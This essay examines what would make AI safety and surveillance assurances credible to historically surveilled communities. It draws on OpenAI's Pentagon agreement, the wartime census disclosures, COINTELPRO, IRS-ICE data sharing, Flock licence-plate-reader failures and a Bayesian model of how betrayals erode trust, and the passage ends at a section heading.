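# What would make AI safety assurances credible to historically surveilled communities

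## Assurances, surveilled communities and the meaning of trust

An AI safety assurance is a statement by a company or government that an AI system is safe, that its use has limits, or that someone oversees it, made to people who cannot check the claim themselves. Surveilled communities are groups that states or companies have monitored because of race, religion, immigration status, politics or sexuality, and many of their members who hear these assurances do not believe them. Philosophers, public health researchers and criminologists were asking when such disbelief is reasonable, and what should change a doubter's mind, long before anyone asked about AI.

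OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is a good example of an AI safety assurance. OpenAI published it on 28 February 2026, a day after agreeing to put its models on the classified networks of the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It named three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions of the "social credit" type. On 2 March, after criticism, OpenAI added contract wording that bars intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals" and extends the bar to personal data that the department buys. On whether the department could use the models for mass surveillance of U.S. persons, OpenAI said it was "confident that this cannot happen".

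Suppose the reader of that sentence is a woman whose parents had a police file for going to political meetings. Even if she doesn't think OpenAI is lying, she would probably ask how she could find out if the sentence turned out to be false. She might also question the words "U.S. persons". In the surveillance law that the clause cites, the phrase covers citizens and lawful permanent residents, so the promise does not cover an undocumented farm worker or a student on a visa.

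### Claims about the model, its use and its oversight

OpenAI's statement mixes three different claims. The first, about the model, is that OpenAI keeps control of its "safety stack", the filters and classifiers it runs around the model, and will not provide a version without guardrails. The second, about use, is that the department will not use the system against people in its own country. The third, about oversight, is that OpenAI engineers with security clearances stay "in the loop", that the classifiers let OpenAI check that nobody crosses the red lines, and that OpenAI can terminate the contract if the government breaks it.

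Assurances about a model's behaviour, the limits on its use, and its oversight can each be true while the others are false. A model can refuse every request that looks like spying while the people who hold it use it to summarise records they should never have collected, one innocuous request at a time. A limit on use can be sincere even if nobody is in a position to notice a breach. An overseer can see everything and lack the power to stop any of it. Evidence for one assurance therefore does little to support the others. Testers can probe a model in a laboratory, but to learn how an agency used it they need records of who asked it for what. The best evidence that oversight works is a case in which the overseer stopped something.

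Critics first challenged the claim about use. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) pointed out that neither party had released the contract, and that the published excerpts depend on the words "intentionally" and "deliberately". American intelligence officials have used such qualifiers before. In March 2013, when a senator asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans, he said no, and then "not wittingly". Documents that Edward Snowden leaked a few months later showed that the agency did so routinely. The government's position is that it may lawfully collect Americans' data while targeting foreigners, which it calls incidental collection. Tech Policy Press' *Five unresolved issues in OpenAI's deal with the Department of Defense* raises the same difficulty, since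 a ban on intentional surveillance leaves open what happens to Americans whose records are already in a large dataset. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count it as "surveillance" if a language model compiled dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases.

Carson co-founded a political action committee that takes money from Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so neither is neutral. But one of The Intercept's points does not depend on their motives. When an X user asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercially available data at scale, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". A declassified government report from 2022 describes the Pentagon and other agencies collecting such data.

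In September, new reporting cast doubt on the claim about the model. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, described contract papers that The Intercept had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. One clause calls for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". Safety-trained models handle requests they should not fulfill largely by refusing them, so the clause is hard to reconcile with a promise of intact guardrails. OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the language. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The wider release ran to more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). OpenAI may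 well be telling the truth about the draft, but even a reader who has followed the affair for six months cannot verify it.

The Intercept noted that OpenAI had not explained how a few of its engineers would supervise a department with over two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. The right to terminate helps only after someone discovers a violation, and an engineer who discovered one on a classified network could not simply describe it in public.

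Some towns make the same three claims about licence plate readers, roadside cameras that use AI to record passing vehicles in a searchable database. They tell residents that the cameras are accurate, that only local police will search the data, and that a supervisor reviews the searches, but promises like these have a poor record.

### Two meanings of safety

A safety assurance can be true without addressing the listener's concern. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied 75 documents, mostly blog posts and opinion pieces, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had published on their own websites by July 2025. They coded each document for the topics the companies raise when discussing safety and the language they use. The companies mention bias and misinformation, but their imagery comes from catastrophe: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, systems that deceive their designers,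 and comparisons with nuclear power stations and test flights. Safety in this sense means that a powerful model does not cause an accident or help a criminal.

De and colleagues also found that the companies spread responsibility across themselves, users and governments but left unclear who would answer for an actual harm. Their method is interpretive, and another team might weigh the same passages differently, but anyone can check the finding against documents outside their sample. In its Pentagon statement, for example, OpenAI explained what it could do if the government broke the contract but did not mention what anyone would owe a person on whom the government had used the system unlawfully.

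Researchers draw a similar boundary. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Of the 2,182 that the model classed as AI safety, 8 mention race and none name Black communities. The sorting rule helps explain these low counts, because it put work on discrimination and privacy loss in a separate category, AI ethics. A better measure is that, of 254 papers about race, 3 describe racial harm as a safety matter. The paper also examined the frameworks in which leading AI developers set out the dangers that would oblige them to act. Most have no trigger for discriminatory harm, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover it.

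For a surveilled group, safety often means that the system will not track you, mistake you for someone else or report you. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes a British exercise in which mixed groups rated possible police uses of AI. Participants repeatedly raised unequal effects, and one said that "minority groups are already a step behind, so AI increases the discrimination". But they disagreed about the risks. One group rated AI transcription and translation of victims' statements low risk, while another rated it unacceptable.

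The two meanings of safety can conflict. More accurate face recognition is safer in the sense that it fails less often, which helps a Black man at risk of a false match but endangers an immigrant hiding from deportation, who fears a correct one. Anthropic describes its tool Clio as a privacy-preserving way to find coordinated misuse across many conversations with its models. Clio also serves safety in the companies' sense, but it does so by watching users, which some of those users fear.

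### Trust, trustworthiness and distrust

If you leave a spare key with a neighbour so that he can feed the cat while you are away, you are trusting him. You rely on him to keep a commitment, and you could be harmed if he doesn't, since he could forget the cat or go through your desk. He is trustworthy if he is able and willing to do what he agreed to do, whatever you think of him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* therefore calls trust an attitude and trustworthiness a property. Trust is also usually specific. You trust this neighbour with the cat, but perhaps not with your car.

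Your trust is warranted when the evidence you have supports it. For example, you have good reason to give your house key to someone who has fed other people's cats for years without anything going missing. Warranted trust can still go wrong, because a careful thief also builds up a good record. You might also give the key to a stranger on a whim and be lucky.

Distrusting a neighbor means believing that he will not keep his commitment. This is different from having no opinion of him because he moved in yesterday, or not relying on him because your sister already has your key. You can distrust him without thinking he means harm, perhaps because he loses things. Similarly, a community can distrust a police department because it believes officers share passwords, even if it doesn't think they are malicious.

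These definitions explain why "increase public trust" is a bad goal by itself. Suppose that the neighbour snoops in one of every five houses he has a key to, whatever people think of him. If ten households give him a key, two of them suffer for it. If he then posts a friendly leaflet through every door and forty more households sign up, ten suffer. The leaflet has multiplied both trust and betrayals by five without making him any more trustworthy. If he had been honest all along, the leaflet would have done some good, since people who distrust him needlessly miss out on his help. But a snoop would post the same leaflet, so it gives nobody a reason to believe him. A better goal is trust that rises and falls with trustworthiness, and some distrust is then a sign of good judgement.

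The neighbour example is misleading because you can choose to keep your key. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) distinguishes the users of an AI system, who choose to work with it, from its subjects, who live with its effects and cannot switch it off. People under surveillance are mostly subjects. Even users may have little choice. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) points out that people who distrust a tool often either go without it or use it anyway because the consequences of refusing are too serious. For a subject, relying on an assurance can mean driving past the camera to a clinic, reporting a burglary, or staying at home on the night the council votes on the contract.

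### Who the communities are and what surveys find

Surveilled communities have different histories and fears. A transgender woman may worry about a camera that misclassifies her or a record that outs her, a Muslim student about a file on his mosque, and an activist about a list of who attended a march. Many people belong to more than one group, and members of the same group disagree. These differences appear in surveys, sometimes in unexpected directions.

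*Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2025) reports a survey of 742 people in the United States. Haimson (2025) explains in *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively* that he and his colleagues added extra trans, nonbinary, disabled and racial minority respondents to a nationally representative sample. They asked whether AI would improve people's lives or work, whether respondents saw it positively, and whether they expected to use it. Nonbinary people were the most negative. Transgender people were also significantly negative, as were disabled people, particularly those who are neurodivergent or have mental health conditions. Women were more negative than men. People of colour, and Black participants in particular, viewed AI more favourably than white participants.

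Haimson cautions against reading this as a sign that AI works well for Black communities, and suggests it reflects a pragmatic or hopeful openness to the technology. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people choose for AI, non-white participants also trusted AI more and were more willing to adopt it. They more often chose "genie" and "god", while white participants preferred "search engine". The finding on gender minorities has less independent support than it can appear to have, because *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people and chatbots, cites two papers for it, and one of those is the Michigan study.

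Larger polls show smaller gaps between Black and white Americans. In Pew Research Center's *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (2026), 46% of white adults, 49% of Black adults, 49% of Hispanic adults and 70% of Asian adults said they use chatbots. The survey was conducted in February 2026 and covered 5,119 adults, according to NextShark's *Asian Americans more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, survey finds*. Asian adults were often more optimistic too, and Pew found that the pattern held after accounting for gender, age, income and education, though its Asian sample represents English speakers only. According to NextShark, they were the only group whose positive views outweighed the negative. That is compatible with the Michigan result, since Black respondents can be more positive than white respondents and still be negative on balance. Pew's *Americans have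 grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that the share of US adults who feel more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026.

None of these polls separates views of the technology from views of the institutions that use it, a distinction that matters here. *Beyond the blank slate* (Guillemet and Korpan, 2025) surveyed 58 Black women in early 2025. It found that 94% were impressed by what AI can do, 81% thought it had many beneficial applications and 73% wanted to use it at work, but only 15% supported its use by law enforcement and 6% believed that organisations use it ethically. The study is preliminary. The researchers recruited through community and personal networks, 15% of the sample is only eight or nine people, and without a comparison group the study cannot show how far Black women's views differ from other people's. Still, the 81% and the 15% come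 from the same respondents, and the gap is too wide to be explained by the small sample.

Distrust of an institution may even make AI more attractive. *Promise or Peril?*, a study built on workshops with 18 Black adults, found participants cautiously optimistic about AI in health care, partly because it could give a second opinion and so bring some fairness into an unjust system. Knowles and colleagues cite work suggesting that people rely more on data-driven decisions when they have lost faith in institutions. If that explains the Michigan finding, a favourable view of AI among Black respondents would not show a police chief whether they believe him, and might even reflect distrust of him. There is too little evidence so far to settle the question.

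To find out whether people trust an assurance, a survey would have to name the institution and the promise, not just ask how they feel about AI. It might ask, "Do you expect this police department to keep its camera data from immigration officers?" Many people would answer by recalling whether the department kept its last promise.

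## How promises about surveillance data have been broken

People who judge an official's assurance by her last one need to know who promised what, what the agency or its computer system then did, who found out and how, and what followed. Officials sometimes lie, as US Public Health Service doctors did to the Black men in the Tuskegee syphilis study. But a sincere official can also be wrong about what her own organisation is doing, repeat what a supplier told her, or keep her word for ten years and then retire and be replaced by someone with other plans.

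Anyone who wants the next promise to hold needs to know whether the last one was broken by a lie or by a database setting that nobody at the police station knew about, because a rule against lying would not fix the setting. The difference may not matter to a person whose record ended up in the wrong hands.

### The wartime census

In 1929 Congress promised people who answered the US census that officials would use their answers only for statistics, that nobody outside the Census Office would see their forms, and that the government would never use the information to harm them.

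The promise held at first. *Discussion* (2006), by the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer, draws on archival records to show that the Justice Department and the military intelligence agencies proposed in late 1939 to open individual census records to investigators. The Census Bureau had repeatedly refused the FBI's requests for such records, including one about a Japanese American. The bureau's director, William Austin, opposed the change, and the government dropped it early in 1940. It feared that fewer people would answer that year's census, and an election was coming.

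A year later Austin had to retire. His successor, J.C. Capt, began working to loosen the law within days of taking the job. His bill passed the Senate but stalled in the House. Four days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, he asked for an executive order to bypass the law but did not get one. In February 1942 he got an amendment into the Second War Powers bill. The New York Times reported that a House committee had moved to "take back the promise" of 1940, and that officials wanted the data to find Japanese residents who had escaped the evacuation of the west coast. Congress passed the bill in March.

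The government publicly repealed its promise to keep census data confidential, but what the Census Bureau then did took much longer to become public. Its block-by-block counts showed the authorities where Japanese Americans lived, during a campaign that put more than 110,000 people in camps. In 2000 the bureau apologised for this but maintained that it had never handed over names. In 2006 Anderson and Seltzer thought it was still unclear whether that was true.

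A year later, researchers found evidence that the Census Bureau had disclosed personal data on people in one city. Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports that the bureau had no records of any such disclosure, so they searched the files of its parent, the Commerce Department. There they found that on 4 August 1943 Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau had asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. The bureau supplied them in seven days. The official reason was a threat against President Roosevelt, but the man who made it had done so 17 months earlier and had since been hospitalized with schizophrenia.

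Seltzer inferred from the speed that the bureau had done this before, but the memos do not mention any other lists of Japanese Americans. Kincannon (2009), in *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer*, objects that the pair treated a disorganised archive as a sign of conspiracy. Charles Louis Kincannon had directed the bureau, so he had a reputation to defend. His general point is fair, but it does not weaken the evidence for the Washington list. Kenneth Prewitt, the director who had apologised in 2000, called the new evidence convincing. He explained that in his time both the available evidence and "Bureau lore" indicated that no names had gone out. His earlier denial was therefore honest, but he was relying on a bureau that had lost track of what it did or had never recorded it.

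Nobody broke the law in 1943, as Fordham University noted when it announced the finding. This is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes statutes will protect them, because the 1929 promise was itself a statute. It lasted until a war gave Congress a reason to change it and the bureau got a director who wanted the change.

The block counts named nobody, so an official could have supplied them without breaking a promise about individual forms. Anderson and Seltzer call such tables "meso data", meaning figures for areas small enough that someone can find and target a group without names. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security tables of this kind on Arab Americans. A bureau official pointed out that the figures were already public. In the Los Angeles Times (2007), Hussam Ayloush of the Council on American-Islamic Relations said many Muslim and Arab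 Americans suspected that federal officials had violated their privacy rights.

Congress restored the confidentiality of the census in 1947. In his proclamation for the 1950 census (reproduced in the Truman Library's *Seventeenth Decennial Census*), President Truman told residents that answering could not harm anyone and specifically ruled out using the answers to regulate immigration. A Japanese American reading this in Washington would have no way of learning about the 1943 list for another 57 years.

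### COINTELPRO

The FBI's case involved deliberate concealment. In 1924 Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone declared that the bureau would concern itself with conduct that broke federal law, not with political opinions. J. Edgar Hoover, whom Stone put in charge, later liked to describe the FBI as a fact-finding agency that left judgement to others. By the 1950s most people on the left assumed that the FBI watched them, but they did not know that it was also trying to wreck their organisations.

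COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", was an FBI operation that ran from 1956 to 1971. It first targeted the Communist Party, then other groups including the Ku Klux Klan, the student left and Black political organisations. In 1967 headquarters told field offices to "expose, disrupt, misdirect, discredit, or otherwise neutralize" Black nationalist groups, and ordered them not to let anyone outside the bureau learn of the programme. Agents forged letters to set allies against each other, contacted employers and planted stories in newspapers. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King Jr. recordings from his hotel rooms with an anonymous letter, which he took as an invitation to kill himself.

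Activists and a reporter uncovered this before any official overseer did. In March 1971 a group of activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent the files they stole to newspapers and members of Congress. One memo recommended more interviews with dissenters, to convince them that there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". Another document included the word COINTELPRO without explaining it. Carl Stern, a television reporter, asked what it meant, sued when the FBI would not tell him, and obtained the first files on the programme in late 1973. A Senate committee under Frank Church then investigated, and in 1976 called COINTELPRO a "sophisticated vigilante operation".

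J. Edgar Hoover ended the FBI's COINTELPRO programme within weeks of the first newspaper stories about it. In 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines that required evidence of a crime or a threat before the FBI could investigate a political group in depth. The guidelines constrained the FBI, but later attorneys general could rewrite them, and several did, most notably after 2001. Courts eventually put tighter limits on New York's police for similar spying.

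A Black activist in 1965 had little way to tell from the outside whether the FBI's assurances were honest. Members of targeted groups who blamed the FBI for their quarrels and lost jobs often sounded paranoid. Some were surely wrong about particular incidents, but they were right that the FBI was running a programme against them.

### Tax records and immigration enforcement

Tax confidentiality in the United States also grew out of a scandal. President Nixon's administration had abused tax records to harass its enemies, and after Watergate Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing them with other agencies except under strict conditions. The promise matters a great deal to immigrants without legal status, because they tell the government where they live when they file taxes. The Daily Signal's *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing*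 explains that the IRS gives taxpayer numbers to people without Social Security numbers so that they can file.

In April 2025 the Treasury and Homeland Security secretaries signed an agreement that let Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) submit the names and addresses of people it believed were in the country illegally, for the IRS to check against its records. *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the acting head of the IRS, Melanie Krause, resigned in protest. Immigrant groups sued, and in court the government made a new promise, that the IRS would follow the letter of the privacy law in carrying out the agreement. That persuaded a federal judge not to block it, and an appeals court in Washington upheld her decision on 24 February 2026, as *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (Bloomberg Government,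 2026) reports.

Among other conditions, the law requires an agency asking for a taxpayer's address to first supply an address for that person. This helps show that the agency is looking for someone in particular, since an agency without a name and address may be searching the records for people to investigate.

ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of as many as 1.28 million people. The IRS's automated procedure accepted a request if the address field held any five- or nine-digit number, even one that was not a real ZIP code, as Raymond (2026) describes in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. The IRS gave ICE 47,289 records before Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly stopped the sharing in November 2025, in a suit by the Center for Taxpayer Rights and others.

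The IRS broke the promise to follow the letter of the law when it shared addresses with ICE. The Washington Post first reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the agency appeared to have breached its safeguards. The IRS then confirmed the breach in a sworn declaration from its chief risk and control officer, Dottie Romo. According to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress tell court IRS unlawfully gave ICE bulk addresses*, Romo filed the declaration "to modify certain prior statements" and acknowledged that the IRS had supplied addresses in response to incomplete requests. Judge Kollar-Kotelly concluded in February 2026 that the agency had broken the law about 42,695 times, or in roughly nine out of ten disclosures.

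On 8 September 2026 the appeals court upheld her order, which bars further disclosures without notice to the court. The two appeal rulings addressed different questions, so they conflict less than they appear to. The February panel considered whether the law allows the IRS to share addresses at all and held that it does, while the September panel considered what the IRS had actually done. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure processed millions of records without individual review, and FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) quotes the court's warning of "steep civil and criminal consequences" for wilful disclosure. Both cases concerned temporary orders, so neither ruling is final.

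ICE already had the addresses. In February, a judge in a separate Massachusetts case barred the agency from using them, and the government appealed. At an October hearing, the appeals judges suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose almost anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

The administration changed its policy openly, much as Congress did in 1942, and that change alone would have alarmed an immigrant who had filed for years on the old understanding. Officials then vouched in court for safeguards that the agency's own software did not apply. It is unclear whether they knew this at the time, and Romo's correction is at least consistent with their not having known.

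The 1943 list stayed secret for 64 years, COINTELPRO for 15 and the faulty tax disclosures for about six months. The tax disclosures came to light sooner partly because a lawsuit was already under way, which forced officials to make statements under oath that they later had to correct. Modern police databases can also log who searched for what, so reporters and auditors can look for misuse by requesting the logs, if they were kept.

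### Flock Safety and the question of who controls sharing

Flock Safety, a company based in Atlanta, runs the best-known network of licence plate readers in the United States. Its software records each vehicle's plate and other details, such as make and model. An officer can search records from her own department's cameras and from the cameras of any department that shares with hers. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation into the company in August 2026, said the network had more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states and scanned over 20 billion vehicles a month.

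Sharing data makes Flock's system useful to police, since stolen cars cross city limits. It also worries immigrants and people who travel for an abortion, who may trust their own town's police but not those of a town 800 miles away. Flock has responded that its customers own the data. Police departments repeat this to residents, typically as a promise that the department decides who gets access.

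However, a department can own its data without controlling access to it, for example if the company storing the data can also open it. To know whether a department controls its data, a resident would need to know which sharing settings exist, who can change them, and whether the department would notice a change.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois passed a law in 2023 that forbids operators of licence plate readers from sharing data to enforce immigration or abortion laws. In the spring of 2025 reporters found that police in Texas had searched Flock cameras across the country for a woman who had left the state for an abortion. The search included data from Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb, whose police chief said he had not known that his department had opted in to the feature that made this possible, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data*.

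In response, the Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, ordered an audit of 12 local police agencies and announced the results in August. His office found that Flock lacked proper safeguards for sharing data, and that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the federal border agency, had access to Illinois cameras through a pilot programme. Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law* reprinted a statement in which the office said that "Flock leadership was unaware of" the pilot.

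An official statement criticizing the surveillance company Flock suggests that its leaders may not have known that people further down the company were giving border agents access. If so, they could have sincerely told a mayor that the agents had none, but the statement gives no evidence for this more forgiving explanation. The chief executive, Garrett Langley, acknowledged that Flock had run "limited pilots" with Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Homeland Security Investigations to combat human trafficking and fentanyl. He added that Flock had no contractual relationship with any Homeland Security agency. Both of his statements can be true, so a customer who asked only about contracts could have received a correct answer without learning about the pilots.

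*Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* (Adams, 2025) quotes a blog post in which Langley wrote that the company had "communicated poorly". He also admitted that Flock had not built separate permissions for federal users. The second admission is more important because better communication would have told police chiefs about the problem without giving them a way to fix it.

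Flock disputed that it had broken the law. Whether sharing is legal under the Illinois statute depends on its purpose, and a Flock spokesperson told the Illinois Times that border agents may have been investigating trafficking or something other than civil immigration offences. She may be right about some searches. But CBP had been asking local police to run immigration-related searches for it, as the news site 404 Media reported and Giannoulias' office confirmed. The office would not discuss the 12 agencies in its sample, citing a continuing investigation, so outsiders cannot tell how typical they were.

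The episode also shows how hard such a law is to enforce. Adams found 14 Illinois departments that published lists of the agencies with access to their data, and those lists included 551 agencies outside the state. Illinois requires each out-of-state agency to declare in writing that it will not use the data for immigration or abortion enforcement. A police force in Texas can sign that declaration and ignore it, and the Illinois law sets no specific penalty for violations.

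Most of the consequences therefore came from Flock itself and from its customers. Flock paused its federal pilots nationwide and put its top lawyer in charge of new compliance tools. Evanston and Oak Park, two towns bordering Chicago, ended their contracts. In September the Evanston RoundTable, a local newspaper, reported that Flock had reinstalled cameras in Evanston without the town's permission.

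### Mountain View

Mountain View, a city in Silicon Valley, seems to have done most things right. Its policy required the police chief or someone he had appointed to approve any other agency's search of its cameras. State law already banned sharing the data with agencies outside California. The police worked with Flock from the start to build these limits into the system, and the chief, Mike Canfield, assured residents that the limits were in place.

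Mountain View, California, turned on its first Flock license plate camera on 14 August 2024. According to the *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (City of Mountain View, 2026), Flock enabled nationwide searches of that camera's data without the police department's permission or knowledge, and the setting stayed on until November. A separate statewide setting let California agencies that the police had never approved search 29 of the city's 30 cameras. The Mountain View Voice reported that more than 250 California agencies had searched the data by the time the department turned off the statewide setting on 5 January 2026.

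The city and the Voice give slightly different accounts of the discovery. The city credits an audit that the police department began itself, and says the Voice's records request arrived during that audit. The Voice says the nationwide setting was discovered after its request. Either way, the police knew about the statewide setting on 5 January, and the city published its statement on 30 January, after a reporter had started asking questions.

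The federal searches that the city identified came from offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives in Kentucky and Tennessee, two Air Force bases, the inspector general of the General Services Administration, and Lake Mead National Recreation Area. Immigration enforcement was not on the list, which is better news for residents afraid of deportation than Illinois had. But Flock had kept no records for those months, so the company could not determine whether the searches had returned any licence plates.

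Canfield turned off all the cameras on 2 February. He said he no longer had confidence in Flock and that the assurances he had given residents were "not grounded in the Flock system's actual practice". The council voted unanimously on 24 February to end the contract.

There is no sign that Canfield lied. He passed on what Flock had told him, as most police chiefs would, and he knew less about the system than the company did. Information passed along this way can end up wrong even if everyone is honest. Suppose engineers tell the sales staff how the system works, the sales staff tell the chief, and the chief tells residents. If each of them gets it right nine times out of ten, independently of the others, residents hear the truth about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The numbers are invented, but even a resident who trusts her police chief completely has reason to doubt what he says about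 somebody else's software.

The city called the episode "a system failure on Flock Safety's part". Some readers of the Voice thought this let the police off too lightly, and one argued that the department should have checked the vendor's default settings itself. They have a point, because requiring the chief's approval for every agency does little if nobody compares the approved agencies with those that are searching. The department eventually made such a check, and it worked.

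### Cancellations and the August 2026 changes

Mountain View was one of many places to drop Flock. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that, as of the end of August 2026, Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, had counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August alone. The group's public tracker includes suspensions and lapsed contracts, and its dates are approximate. Even if every entry is right, most customers have stayed, since Flock already had cameras in more than 4,000 communities a year earlier. *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (Diaz, 2026) reports that some of those that left switched to competitors that privacy experts consider no better. Even so, Flock announced in early December that it was cutting 28% of its staff,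 and blamed slower growth and cancellations over privacy.

On 13 August, during that wave, Flock announced changes to its system, which Rankin and Lauer (2026) describe in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*. The company cut the standard period for keeping data from 30 days to seven, with exceptions for evidence in a case. Officers must enter a code that ties each search to a specific case. Each department can choose the types of offence for which outside agencies may search its data, and so can refuse searches related to immigration. By 1 January every police customer must also use a tool that looks for unusual searches and locks the officer out until the department reviews them. Several of these features were already optional, and Langley presented the change as making them compulsory.

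The announcement followed a run of stories about officers who misused the cameras. The Washington Post had found about 50 who were accused or charged, many for tracking current or former partners. The new rules address that problem fairly well, because an officer who wants to track his ex-wife now has to invent a case number, and software may flag him if he looks her up every night.

These safeguards are less suited to what happened in Illinois and Mountain View. In Illinois, Flock itself gave border agents access, and in Mountain View it turned on a setting that the police had not asked for. A tool that detects unusual behaviour by officers would not catch either. The filter by offence depends on searchers giving an honest reason and on Flock not changing the filter. The shorter retention period would still help, because nobody can search deleted records, whatever their motives or the settings.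 But seven days of records are enough to show where someone sleeps and which clinic she visited that week.

The American Civil Liberties Union made a similar distinction, saying the shorter retention period could be "a step in the right direction" but calling the rest "retreads". Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, which has sued over the technology, called the package "window dressing" because police would still decide whom to search for. He wants judges to make that decision by issuing warrants. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor who studies police surveillance, thought the changes "better than the opposite" and wanted checks by judges and continuing democratic control over the rules.

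Supporters mostly defended the cameras. Flock says they have helped close about a million investigations and find some 10,000 missing people in the past year, and police forces credit them with arrests. Flock's figures do not show how many of those cases police would have solved anyway. Chuck Wexler, who directs the Police Executive Research Forum, a policing think tank, thought privacy and crime prevention could be balanced, but more likely through police departments' policies than through changes by the company. The best evidence for the new rules came from Savannah, Georgia, which fired six police employees that same week over improper use of the system. The department had learned of the misuse through Flock's audit function, which was still voluntary at the time.

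Tempe, Arizona, turned off its surveillance cameras 13 days after the announcement and decided not to look for another supplier. As Gioino (2026) recounts in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*, the city had audited the system every month and found no misuse, and police had used the cameras to help solve crimes. But the mayor, Corey Woods, said, "The risk of misuse is too great." Three hours later Cave Creek, a more conservative town nearby, turned off its cameras too. Its officials had concluded that they could not guarantee anyone's privacy once residents' data left the town.

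## When distrust is the rational response

Tempe's decision to turn off its cameras is understandable because such decisions depend on both the evidence and how much harm would follow if a promise were broken. A mayor can be fairly sure of his own police and still think the cameras aren't worth the risk. Simple mathematics can show how far a piece of evidence should change a careful person's belief, and how strong that belief must be before she acts on it.

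### What one betrayal does to a belief

Two economists needed such mathematics to explain why older Black men died earlier after newspapers exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972. Alsan and Wanamaker (2017), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, describe a patient who does not know which of two worlds she lives in. In the good world a share q of doctors is trustworthy, where q is more than half. In the bad world the share is only 1 − q. She starts with a prior, meaning the probability π that she gives to the good world before she has any experience of it. Then she sees a doctor, who treats her well or badly. After bad treatment, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives her this new belief in the good world:

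π(1 − q) / [π(1 − q) + (1 − π)q]

The top line is the chance that the world is good and she met a bad doctor. The bottom line adds the chance that the world is bad and she met one of its many bad doctors, so it covers every way she could have had this experience.

The same formula works for a police department or a technology company. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 0.70 probability that a police department is trustworthy, and q is 0.8. An untrustworthy department then betrays people in 80% of cases and a trustworthy one in 20%, since even a good department sometimes gets a database setting wrong. If the department breaks a promise, her probability that it is trustworthy falls to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or about 0.37. These numbers are invented, but they show that a single betrayal can rationally lead a fairly confident person to think the department is probably untrustworthy.

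This calculation is quicker with odds. A probability of 0.70 is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the promise is true divided by its probability if the promise is false, and for this betrayal it is a quarter. Multiplying 2.33 by a quarter gives odds of 0.58, which is a probability of 0.37, as before.

Alsan and Wanamaker use the model to show why the same news affects people differently. Suppose three patients start at 0.70 and later learn about Tuskegee, which the model treats as one bad signal. The patient whose own doctor had treated her well was at 0.90 before the news and drops back to 0.70. The patient who had never seen a doctor drops to 0.37, and the one whose doctor had already mistreated her ends at 0.13. A fourth person, whom the economists call "far" from the event, doesn't change his mind, because the news never reaches him or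 he doesn't think it concerns people like him.

The right value of q for a real betrayal can only be estimated, and it varies a great deal. An honest agency could hardly have run COINTELPRO for 15 years under orders of secrecy, so learning about it should have changed people's judgment by much more than a factor of four. A wrong default setting, though, could happen to a well-run police department, so Mountain View's discovery is weaker evidence about its police than about Flock, which controlled the setting. The 1943 census list is only weak evidence about today's Census Bureau, because the staff and the law have both changed.

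### What assurances and audits add

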